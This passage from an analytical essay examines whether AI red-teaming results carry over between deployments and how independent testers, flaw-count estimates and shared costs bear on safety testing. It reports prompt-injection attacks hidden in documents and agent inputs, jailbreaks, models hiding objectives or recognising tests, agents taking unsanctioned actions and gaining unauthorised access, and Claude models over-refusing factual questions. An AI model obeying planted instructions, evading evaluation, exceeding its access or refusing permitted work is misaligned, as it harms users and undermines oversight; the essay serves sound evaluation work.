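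The case against transfer is based on experiments that take one model and change the layers around it. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt. For example, one kind told the model to answer directly, and another told it to refuse anything that might enable harm.

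A refusal rate mixes two things: how well the model tells unsafe requests from safe ones, and how willing it is to refuse in general. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated them with a method from psychology called signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses by mistake. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

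*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones more accurately. A lower *c* means the model refuses more of both.

The system prompt had little effect on *d′*. The kind of prompt explained about 8 per cent of the variation in *d′* that the other factors left over, while the choice of model explained 91 per cent on the same measure. The prompt had more effect on *c*, where it explained 29 per cent. Average *c* fell from 0.55 under prompts that favoured answering to 0.30 under prompts that favoured refusing, and it fell for all 13 models. For a model with a *d′* of 2.4, about the average in the study, this change would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74 to 82 per cent and refusals of safe ones from 4 to 7 per cent.

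The hospital group's finding that the model refused 94 per cent of harmful requests partly reflects the group's own instructions to the model. If the group also reports the percentage of harmless requests the model refused, the bank can calculate *d′*, a measure of how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, which is more likely to hold for the bank's own product.

The finding is less certain for the three frontier models, because cost limited their tests to 28–30 requests each. A person who checked 105 of their responses agreed with the automated labels on only 69 per cent. Each prompt also had only one aim, while a real product's system prompt may have dozens, and the product may also have tools and a conversation history.

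### What documents change

Adding documents can have a larger effect. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Eight of the eleven gave markedly more unsafe answers when they had the passages. The share of Llama-3-8B's answers that were unsafe rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent, and the number of risk categories in which it had weaknesses rose from seven to all 16.

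Harmful passages explain only part of this. Nearly 95 per cent of the sets of passages contained no harmful answer, and Llama-3-8B answered unsafely 7.9 per cent of the time with those sets. The effect also depended on the model. With harmless passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent.

An and colleagues also checked which flaws remained when they gave the model documents. Many of the questions that drew unsafe answers from the bare model still did, and so did some that it had answered safely. But attacks they had built specifically to break the bare model tended to fail once it had documents. A red team that tests only the bare model may therefore miss flaws that the product has and report others that it doesn't.

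A controlled follow-up suggests that the content of the documents matters more than their mere presence. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, asked five small open-weight models 346 harmful questions under four conditions:

- With no documents, the share of questions that the models answered correctly ranged from 6.4 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B to 26.0 per cent for Ministral-3-8B.
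- With a document that contained the answer, those two models rose to 41.3 and 90.7 per cent, and the other three also rose steeply.
- With documents on the same topic that did not contain the answer, the rate of harmful responses returned to roughly its original level or below in three models, and stayed higher in the other two, most clearly in Qwen-2.5-7B.
- With random harmless documents, all five models behaved more safely than in any other condition.

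An and colleagues found that the models that were safest without documents were mostly still the safest with them. In the follow-up, this held for the two safest models, but Qwen-2.5-7B was third safest without documents and the least safe when a document contained the answer. A deployer that chose it based on a test without documents could have been badly misled.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training examples are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models on two ordinary collections of questions and answers, saving 150 versions during the process. They tested the models with 440 unsafe requests. In every case, fine-tuning substantially increased the share of these requests that the model fulfilled.

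The size of the increase was hard to predict. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, the model from one run fulfilled 73 per cent of the unsafe requests and the model from another fulfilled 82 per cent. So even if two tutoring companies fine-tuned the same model on the same lessons, neither could safely rely on the other's score.

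The evidence is more mixed for fine-tuned models that people have released. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared the safety of publicly available versions of two small models with that of the official chat versions, scoring each out of 100.

| Starting model | Largest loss of safety | Largest gain in safety | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.5 points | 6.2 points | Loss of 4.9 points |
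| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.5 points | 18.5 points | Gain of 0.7 points |

The Llama average includes the model with the largest loss, the raw version from before chat training. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. The Qwen versions were no less safe on average, but their score for accepting harmless requests fell by 20.1 points. A model's description was also a poor guide to its safety. One Llama version altered specifically to remove its refusals lost only 1.9 points for safety.

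These results don't directly contradict Fraser and colleagues', since the two teams used different models, training data and tests, but they cast doubt on the claim that fine-tuning always makes a model less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, from the same Canadian research council as Fraser, found that the verdict on a fine-tuned model's safety can depend on the choice of benchmark and automated judge. Fine-tuned models sometimes reply to safety tests with incoherent text, which the judges score unreliably. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medically fine-tuned models was consistently safer than the models it came from, while three others were less safe.

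Repairs may carry over between related models better than test scores do. Han and Takahashi calculated a small correction from each official chat model and applied it to all of that model's descendants without retraining them. This raised the Llama group's safety scores by an average of 8.5 points. The correction had worse side effects on the Qwen group, including more refusals of harmless requests, and Han and Takahashi did not test it against people trying to defeat it. Still, if such repairs work more generally, deployers of related models would gain from sharing them even when they could not rely on each other's test results.

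### What the agent software changes

The largest differences come from the harness, which is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it instructions, tools and memory and calling it repeatedly. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, first alone and then inside five scientific agents. GPT-5.2 alone gave a harmful answer to 2 per cent of the plain requests in at least one of three tries. The figure rose to 72 per cent inside an agent called DrugAgent but stayed at 2 per cent inside another, STELLA.

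Newer models withstood plain requests better. DrugAgent added 46 points to GPT-5.5's rate, 18 to GPT-5.6-Luna's and none to GPT-6-Luna's. But when Lee and colleagues used an attack that adapts to the model's replies, GPT-6-Luna's rate rose from 2 per cent alone to between 8 and 30 per cent inside the agents. Some combinations were safer than the model alone, and one agent reduced GPT-5.2's rate under this attack by 20 points. Lee and colleagues do not yet know which parts of the harnesses caused the changes, so a deployer can't predict the effect from a description of its own harness.

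*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation in general-purpose agents. It tested them on 128 simulated tasks, each with a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent would read. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 54.7 per cent of the time in the OpenClaw harness, 23.8 per cent in Hermes and 12.6 per cent in Nanobot. The harness could also change which model looked safer. Attacks succeeded less often on MiniMax M3 than on GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw, but more often in Nanobot.

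Some results held across all three harnesses. Of the four models that Bai and colleagues tested in all of them, Kimi K2.6 had the highest attack success rate each time, though only narrowly in Hermes. All three harnesses were also most vulnerable when the agent was setting up connections, passwords and security settings. A bank could therefore learn where to look for weaknesses from a hospital group that uses a different harness, even if it learned nothing about how often an attack would succeed.

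Other comparisons found smaller effects. In *ClawSafety* (2026), the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 40.0 per cent in OpenClaw to 48.6 per cent in Nanobot. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that differences in each harness's effect across benchmarks explained 1.5 per cent of the variation in results, slightly less than the 1.9 per cent explained by differences in each model's performance across benchmarks. The model still matters a great deal when the harness is the same. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) tested two models in one coding harness and found them equally competent, but the attack success rate was 39.3 percentage points higher for one than for the other. It also found that the choice of harness affected safety more in stronger models than in weaker ones, so this problem may persist as models improve.

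### The same model with different people

Two organisations could use an identical product and still get different results, because they serve different people. This happened to hospitals with a much simpler kind of model. Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, offers a tool that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version was a formula with fixed coefficients. The hospitals that used it therefore all had exactly the same model.

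Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the tool in 2021, and several other teams tested it. The usual measure for such tools is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version. A hospital that relied on the best of these results might have had a tool no better than chance on its own wards.

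Epic released a second version, which is trained locally, in November 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays at four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a clear improvement, but the new version also uses a different type of algorithm, so local training may not explain all of the gain. Results still varied considerably between institutions, most alerts were false alarms, and the study recommends that every hospital validate the tool for itself. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction tools, not just the one for sepsis, performed worse and less consistently in outside tests than in the company's own.

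The sepsis tool is a better guide to some flaws in a language model than to others. Its accuracy depends on the patients and on how staff keep records, and the same is probably true of an assistant that drafts discharge letters. Whether a language model follows an instruction hidden in a letter depends much less on who the patients are.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed the "component-sharing hypothesis", which predicts that systems built from the same parts, such as the same model, will more often fail the same people. To measure this, they divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. Suppose two systems each fail 10 per cent of people. If their failures were unrelated, 1 per cent of people would be failed by both. If 3 per cent actually are, the ratio is 3.

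Systems trained on the same data generally had higher ratios, as the hypothesis predicts. The results for shared foundation models were mixed. In tests with images, systems trained from scratch had more failures in common than systems built on a shared model. In tests with text, systems that left the shared model's weights unchanged had more failures in common than those that fine-tuned it. Bommasani and colleagues used small models that classified images and text, so their numbers are now mainly of historical interest. But they found that the effect of sharing a model depends on how each deployer adapts it.

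Work on current language models gives more support to the hypothesis, at least for ordinary mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that errors on forecasting questions correlated at 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. But Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that such figures depend on what one expects from independent models. If some questions are hard for all models, they will make the same mistakes without sharing a flaw.

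### Which flaws carry over

The evidence suggests that some kinds of flaw belong mostly to the model and others mostly to the deployment. The table sorts them roughly, and its first row is based largely on Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiments with system prompts.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Does it carry over to other deployments of the model? | What to do with another deployer's report |
|---|---|---|---|
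| Poor judgement of which requests are dangerous | The model confuses a nurse's question about doses with a poisoner's | Mostly, if the weights are the same | Assume it applies until a local test suggests otherwise |
| Obeying instructions hidden in documents | The referral-letter trick | Often, but not on every attempt | Adapt the attack and try it several times |
| Refusing too rarely or too often | The model refuses 94 per cent of harmful requests | The rate can move either way with the prompt, documents, fine-tuning or harness | Measure the rate again |
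| Badly designed tools or permissions | The assistant freezes a card without checking who is asking | Not directly, though similar products may have similar faults | Look for an equivalent |
| Poor performance for particular people or records | Letters are less accurate for patients with long histories | Unreliably | Test on local cases |

Reports of flaws are more useful to other deployers than reports of success. An and colleagues' results show why. When they gave the model documents, many of its unsafe answers stayed unsafe, but many of its safe answers became unsafe.

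The bank should therefore take the referral-letter trick seriously. Both assistants read material from outsiders, and in the 2025 competition attacks hidden in such material succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly into the chat. The bank's tester would have to replace the patient's details with something that matters at a bank, such as freezing a stranger's card. The bank should also run the test more than once. If the trick works on half of all attempts, a single test has a 50 per cent chance of missing it, but the chance that five tests all miss it is only about 3 per cent.

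The two organisations should also check whether they run the same version of the model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of successful attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. If the bank runs an older release, its assistant may still have a flaw that the hospital group's assistant no longer has.

The bank's findings are less useful to the hospital group. It has no cards to freeze, so it can only ask whether its own assistant might save a draft to the wrong patient's record. The bank's refusal rates would be little help, because the hospital group's documents are full of drug doses and its doctors have good reason to ask about them. To find out whether the letters are accurate, the hospital group needs its own patients' records and people who can judge the results, and the bank's testing can't supply either.

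The tutoring company has the most testing to do for itself. It should try the attacks that the others report, and repeat its own safety tests after each round of fine-tuning, even if the lessons have barely changed. It should also check that the model hasn't started refusing ordinary schoolwork, which the Qwen versions' results suggest could happen. Some of the flaws that the other organisations find will not be flaws for the tutoring company. Goh and colleagues exempt a biology tutor from their tests for medical advice because pupils are supposed to get answers about medical subjects. The bank might reasonably report a failure if the model explained how insulin works, but the tutoring company would want its homework helper to explain it.

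## What a second independent test adds

The three organisations could also each red-team the bare model before they build anything. Whether the second and third tests are worthwhile depends on their purpose. Another team may find flaws that the first missed, or check whether the first team's results are correct. The teams can also compare their lists of flaws to estimate how many remain undiscovered. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) presents the developers' case that outside assessment can confirm safety claims, add independence of method and supplement expertise.

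These aims call for different tests. To check a reported result, a team should copy the original test closely, so that a different outcome points to a mistake rather than a change of method. To find new flaws, it should use mostly different methods. If its results will be used to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered, it must not see the other team's list of flaws until it has finished testing.

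### Estimating how many flaws remain

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching more. The share of marked fish in the second catch is roughly the share of the lake's fish that they marked. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for estimating the number of flaws.

Suppose the hospital group's red team finds 40 flaws in the model. The bank's team, working separately, finds 30, including 12 of those 40, or 30 per cent. If the hospital group's 40 are a fair sample of all the flaws, the bank's team has found about 30 per cent of all the flaws too. Since it found 30, the model has about 100 flaws in total.

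In general, let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers the two teams find, *m* the number they both find, and *N* the total. Then:

*m* / *n*₁ = *n*₂ / *N*

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 of the estimated 100 remain unfound. That estimate is rough. With the usual correction for small samples, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the total runs from about 65 to 129, which would leave about 7 to 71 flaws unfound.

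Organisations that plan to pool their findings can still make this estimate if they swap lists only after both have finished testing. They also have to agree on what counts as the same flaw. If the hospital group's hidden sentence and the bank's use the same trick in different words, someone must decide whether that is one flaw or two. If the teams had judged that only six of their flaws matched, the estimate would have doubled to 200.

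A bigger problem is that some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose the model has 200 flaws, of which 80 are easy to find and 120 are hard. The hospital group's team finds 36 easy ones and 4 hard ones, and the bank's team finds 27 easy ones and 3 hard ones. If each team finds flaws of each kind at random, they will have about 12 in common, nearly all of them easy. The teams' figures are the same as before (40, 30 and 12), so the estimate is still 100, but the true number of unfound flaws is 142.

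The size of the error depends on how far the same flaws are easy for both teams. Let *p* be the chance that the hospital group's team finds a particular flaw, and *q* the chance that the bank's team does. Both vary from flaw to flaw, with averages *p̄* and *q̄*. The expected overlap is then *N* × (*p̄* × *q̄* + cov(*p*, *q*)), where the covariance, cov(*p*, *q*), is positive if flaws that are easy for one team tend to be easy for the other. Putting this into the formula gives:

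estimate ≈ *N* / (1 + cov(*p*, *q*) / (*p̄* × *q̄*))

In the example the bottom line is about 2, so the estimate is half the true total. But if the hospital group's team tries only hidden instructions and the bank's team tries only requests for dangerous information, their lists will barely overlap, and the estimate will be far too high. For two general red teams, the estimate is more likely to be too low, so it is safer to read it as a minimum.

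### Why separate teams miss the same things

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested a similar assumption about software. Some engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having several people write the same program separately, since the programs would be unlikely to fail together if their faults were unrelated. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simplified missile-defence problem, then ran every program on a million inputs.

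Each program was very reliable, and six never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input roughly 130 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Some students had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes in the same difficult part of the problem.

This result comes from one problem and one group of students, and writing a program is not the same as testing a model. But it arose because people who never speak to each other can still find the same things hard, and that is probably true of red teams as well.

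Studies of software vulnerabilities differ on how often separate searchers find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied about 200 "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. They estimated that after a year, outsiders would have found only 5.7 per cent of a typical private stockpile. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent had more than one independent discoverer within a year. The estimates differ partly because they draw on different sources, and the flaws in a private stockpile may well be harder to find than those that researchers report to a software company.

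Even the higher estimate suggests that most of what a second searcher finds is new. This is consistent with Knight and Leveson, because if a program has thousands of flaws, two searchers may overlap far more than chance would predict and still find mostly different ones. But the figures may not apply to AI models. Software researchers choose from many programs and search different parts of them, while two red teams that test the same model in the same week, perhaps starting from the same published attacks, would probably find the same flaws more often. The 2026 competition can't settle this, because although successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, the results don't include a count of distinct flaws.

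Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied what can be lost when firms rely on the same ranking of job candidates. In their model, two firms choose from the same candidates, one after the other, and each can use its own ranking or a shared one. Their argument can be applied to relying on one evaluator for safety testing if the "candidates" are suspected flaws and the hospital group and the bank can each investigate only one.

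If both use the same evaluator's ranking, the hospital group investigates the flaw at the top and the bank investigates the next one down. Suppose instead that the bank has its own ranking, which is just as accurate but independent. When both rankings have the same flaw at the top, the bank moves to second place on its list, and on average gains and loses nothing. When they differ, the bank investigates its own first choice and not somebody else's second choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that the bank's average gain is:

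E[(π₁ − π₂) × 1(π₁ ≠ σ₁)]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the values of the first and second items on the bank's list, σ₁ is the first item on the shared list, and the last term is 1 when the two first choices differ and 0 when they agree. The gain is positive as long as a first choice is still better on average than a second choice when the rankings disagree.

Their main theorem shows that a more accurate evaluator can make the combined result worse. Under this condition and one other, there is always some shared ranking that is more accurate than the private ones but leaves the two firms worse off in total than if both had kept their private rankings. Each firm would still choose the shared ranking because it is more accurate.

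The theorem is a limited argument for using several testers. It shows only that such a ranking exists, and both firms do better with a shared evaluator if it is accurate enough. It also relies on the two firms having to choose different items. If the bank only wants to know whether one particular attack works on the model, it should use the most accurate tester it can find, even if the hospital group has used the same one.

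*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains when a repeat can help, by studying learning programs that all train on the same set of examples. Some errors come from randomness in training, and running the program again may correct them. Other errors occur because the examples leave something out, such as a small group of people, and rerunning the program on the same examples cannot correct those. In the paper's worst case, each tenfold reduction in the chance that every program fails on the same person requires the same amount of additional independent data.

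Red-teaming probably has a similar problem. If the bank reruns the hospital group's prompts, it may catch a failure that occurs on one attempt in five and that the hospital group missed by chance. But if those prompts were all in English, rerunning them won't reveal failures that occur only in other languages.

### What outside testers have found in AI models

Some outsiders have found flaws that the developer missed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US government's testing centre had found two new security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on its user's behalf. The centre's staff first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the holes useless. They then combined the holes with an attack that hijacks the agent through what it reads. In about half of their attempts, they could control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user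 had logged in. A team that knew only about conventional hacking, or only about language models, might well have given up before finding this combination. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, each using tests it had developed for its own models. Anthropic's team found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than it expected to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or planning attacks, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in most respects. OpenAI's team found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted some jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's refusals) less well than o3. In a test of factual accuracy,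 the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions.

Those models are now old. Each company also knew its own tests and models better than its rival's, so the comparisons between the models may not have been fair. The results don't show how much each developer already knew, but they do show that a rival's tests can change how a model is assessed, even when both companies employ people with similar training.

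A third kind of discovery comes from chance. The UK institute was testing how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack a simulated network when the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models were off. A tester doing only five runs would have had a 31 per cent chance of seeing no such actions.

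Preparing for an outside review can reveal incidents that an internal search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

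Both rounds of searching found the same four incidents, so capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, with none left to find. But this estimate assumes that the two rounds were independent, and they were not. The same company ran both, the people who designed the second already knew about all four incidents, and AI systems did much of the reading each time. Both searches could have missed a kind of incident that the AI reviewers did not recognise as serious.

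Government institutes have also tested models together, in exercises run by their international network. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, made-up answers and ability in several languages. In 2025 a larger group tested two open-weight models in ten languages and found that the models' safeguards varied by language and by type of harm. The group also found the automated judges unreliable enough to need human checks. Institutes that tested only in English would have missed the differences between languages, however many took part. A later exercise tested agents, whose results are harder to replicate because, as OpenAI points out, they also depend on the harness.

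### When the tester agrees with the result but not the reasons

Another outside team can also read the developer's evidence and judge whether it supports the conclusion. This can catch mistakes that a new test would not, though it is not an independent replication because nobody tests the model again.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and examined its claim that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence came from a survey about how people used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much about the overall risk. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

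Something similar happened with the next report, from August 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR whether the company's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

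When the next model arrives, it will matter whether the risk was low because the safeguards worked or because the model was not capable enough, even if the bank sees little practical difference now. Effective safeguards may keep working, but a limit on capability disappears as models improve, and the bank should then stop relying on the old assessment.

A separate review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agrees that the risk from AI speeding up AI research was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

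Such reviews can only be as precise as the claims they check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies do not make structured, standard safety claims that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Without these, reviewers have to compare one judgement with another.

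### What a clean result is worth

A team may also run its tests and find nothing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out how much that should reassure anyone. Suppose a model is either risky, with a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, or acceptable, with one in 2,000. The chance of getting no harmful answers from 520 prompts is 0.999⁵²⁰ for the risky model and 0.9995⁵²⁰ for the acceptable one, a ratio of 0.77. If the bank thought the two equally likely before the test, it should now put the chance that the model is risky at about 43 per cent.

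A second clean test with 520 new prompts reduces this only to 37 per cent. Making the odds ten times better would take about 4,600 clean prompts, or nearly nine such tests. For a more common harm, where the risky model fails on one prompt in 100 and the acceptable one on one in 200, 458 clean prompts are enough to do the same. More tests of the same size are therefore hardly needed for common failures and add little for very rare ones.

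A better test can provide more evidence than a longer one. Kaur imagines a red team that succeeds against 90 per cent of risky models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One failure by that team is as reassuring as about 4,400 clean prompts of the first kind. But if a team's attacks worked almost as often on acceptable models as on risky ones, its failure would be very weak evidence that a model is acceptable. How often a team breaks models is therefore a poor guide to how informative its tests are.

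These calculations assume that each test gives fresh evidence, so they are unreliable if the model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a risky model has learned to recognise and pass every test. Then, however many tests the model passes, the odds that it is risky cannot fall below a fifth of their starting value. If the bank initially saw a 20 per cent chance that the model was risky, clean results could not reduce that to less than about 5 per cent. Kaur makes the general point that adding more tests cannot solve this problem when one hidden policy determines the model's behaviour in all of them.

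Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Another tester helps with this only if its test looks different to the model, for example because it uses real customers' conversations or examines the model's internal states.

### Testers with ties to the developer, and testers without access

Two testing teams can be more or less independent of each other. Besides depending on the same developers for access and income, they may have learned from the same papers or use the same automated judge. Any of these could make them miss the same flaws or describe them in the same mild terms.

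METR is the most contested example. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any power it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would require METR to withdraw. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics object to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about AI risk.

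METR has severely criticised Anthropic's reasoning and caught at least one plain mistake, but it accepted in all three of its 2026 reviews that the risk was low. One would expect that agreement if the risk really was low, but also if METR and Anthropic shared the same assumptions. A reviewer from a different background would therefore be useful even to someone who trusts METR completely.

Developers also control much of what testers can publish. Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it made no redactions. It could redact a later assessment but not veto it. That assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions,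 but readers cannot check how it reached them.

Testers who want more freedom to publish may have to give up early access. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recorded that under OpenAI's terms for GPT-5, only evaluators who tested the released model on their own could publish without approval. A bank that tests the ordinary commercial version has much less access than METR, but it may be more independent in what it can publish.

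Timing also limits what outside testers can find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have prevented incidents that arose earlier in development, including the one in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it now provides embedded evaluators, but the argument is good. If every outside team tests only the finished model, they all miss what happened earlier in development.

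*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published by Anthropic in 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model text and read its replies, did not. The experiment was small, but it suggests that several testers using the ordinary interface may be less useful than one with access to the weights and training data. Planting a known flaw is also a useful way to check a tester, because everyone can see whether the tester finds it.

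A tester can also lose access to models for reasons unrelated to the tester. The American request to keep new models from the UK institute, since dropped, reportedly covered those that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 22 September 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Deployers could not have relied on a British check of every new model that month.

### When to stop paying for more tests

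An extra test is worth buying if the harm it is likely to prevent would cost more than the test. That harm depends on how many new flaws the team finds, what share of them somebody fixes, and how much damage each fix avoids on average, and any of these can be low.

Each additional team of similar skill finds fewer new flaws. The table continues the earlier example, assuming that every later team is as good as the bank's. In one column the model has 100 flaws, all equally easy to find, and in the other it has 80 that are easy to find and 120 that are hard.

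| | New flaws if all 100 are equally easy to find | New flaws if 80 are easy and 120 are hard |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital group's team | 40 | 40 |
| Bank's team | 18 | 18 |
| Third team | 13 | 13 |
| Fourth team | 9 | 9 |
| Fifth team | 6 | 7 |
| Sixth team | 4 | 5 |
| Still unfound | 10 | 108 |

The organisations paying for these tests would see almost the same results in both cases. By the sixth team, they might reasonably decide that four or five more flaws are not worth the price. But they would be wrong to conclude that few flaws remain, since in one case there are 108. If a team with different skills found just a tenth of the remaining hard flaws, it would add about ten, twice as many as the sixth team. It therefore makes sense to stop hiring similar teams long before ending testing altogether.

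The benefit of another test may be limited most by how few of the flaws it finds get fixed. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 outside reports. For 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific, proportionate response linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these without announcing it, as security teams often do, so the true share fixed is probably higher than the remaining 14 per cent. If developers acted on only 14 per cent, the third team's 13 new flaws would lead to about two fixes.

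The bank can't retrain the model, so it depends on the developer for many repairs. It can still add a filter, remove a tool, delay its launch or choose another supplier. Before it pays for another test of the bare model, it should decide which of these it would do if the test went badly. If the contract is signed and the launch date is fixed, the money would probably be better spent on testing the card-freezing tool, which the bank can change itself.

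## What duplicated testing costs and who has reason to pay

Testing the base model is a better use of the bank's money if other organisations have the same need and split the bill. Suppose *N* deployers use the model. A thorough base-model test costs *B*, a deployment test costs *L*, and each deployer that shares results spends *S* on writing up its own findings and on reading and checking other people's. If every deployer does all its own testing, the total cost is:

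*N*(*B* + *L*)

If *k* teams test the base model on everybody's behalf and each deployer tests only its own product, the total is:

*kB* + *N*(*L* + *S*)

The table uses invented figures to illustrate this: 200 deployers, $500,000 for a base-model test, $50,000 for a deployment test and $10,000 for sharing.

| Arrangement | Base-model tests | Deployment tests | Sharing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
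| Every deployer tests everything | $100 million | $10 million | None | $110 million |
| One shared base-model test | $0.5 million | $10 million | $2 million | $12.5 million |
| Three shared base-model tests | $1.5 million | $10 million | $2 million | $13.5 million |

The second and third shared tests together cost each deployer only $5,000, so with this many deployers, expense is a weak objection to hiring several independent teams.

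Sharing saves money as long as *S* is less than *B*(1 − *k*/*N*), which is $492,500 with three shared tests. It stops saving money if the base-model test is cheap, if there are very few deployers, or if the results don't carry over to their products. If fine-tuning and added documents force each deployer to repeat a fifth of the base-model test, the total rises by $20 million. That increase is more than the whole scheme costs with three shared tests, but the new total is still far below $110 million.

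### Why the usual failure is too little testing

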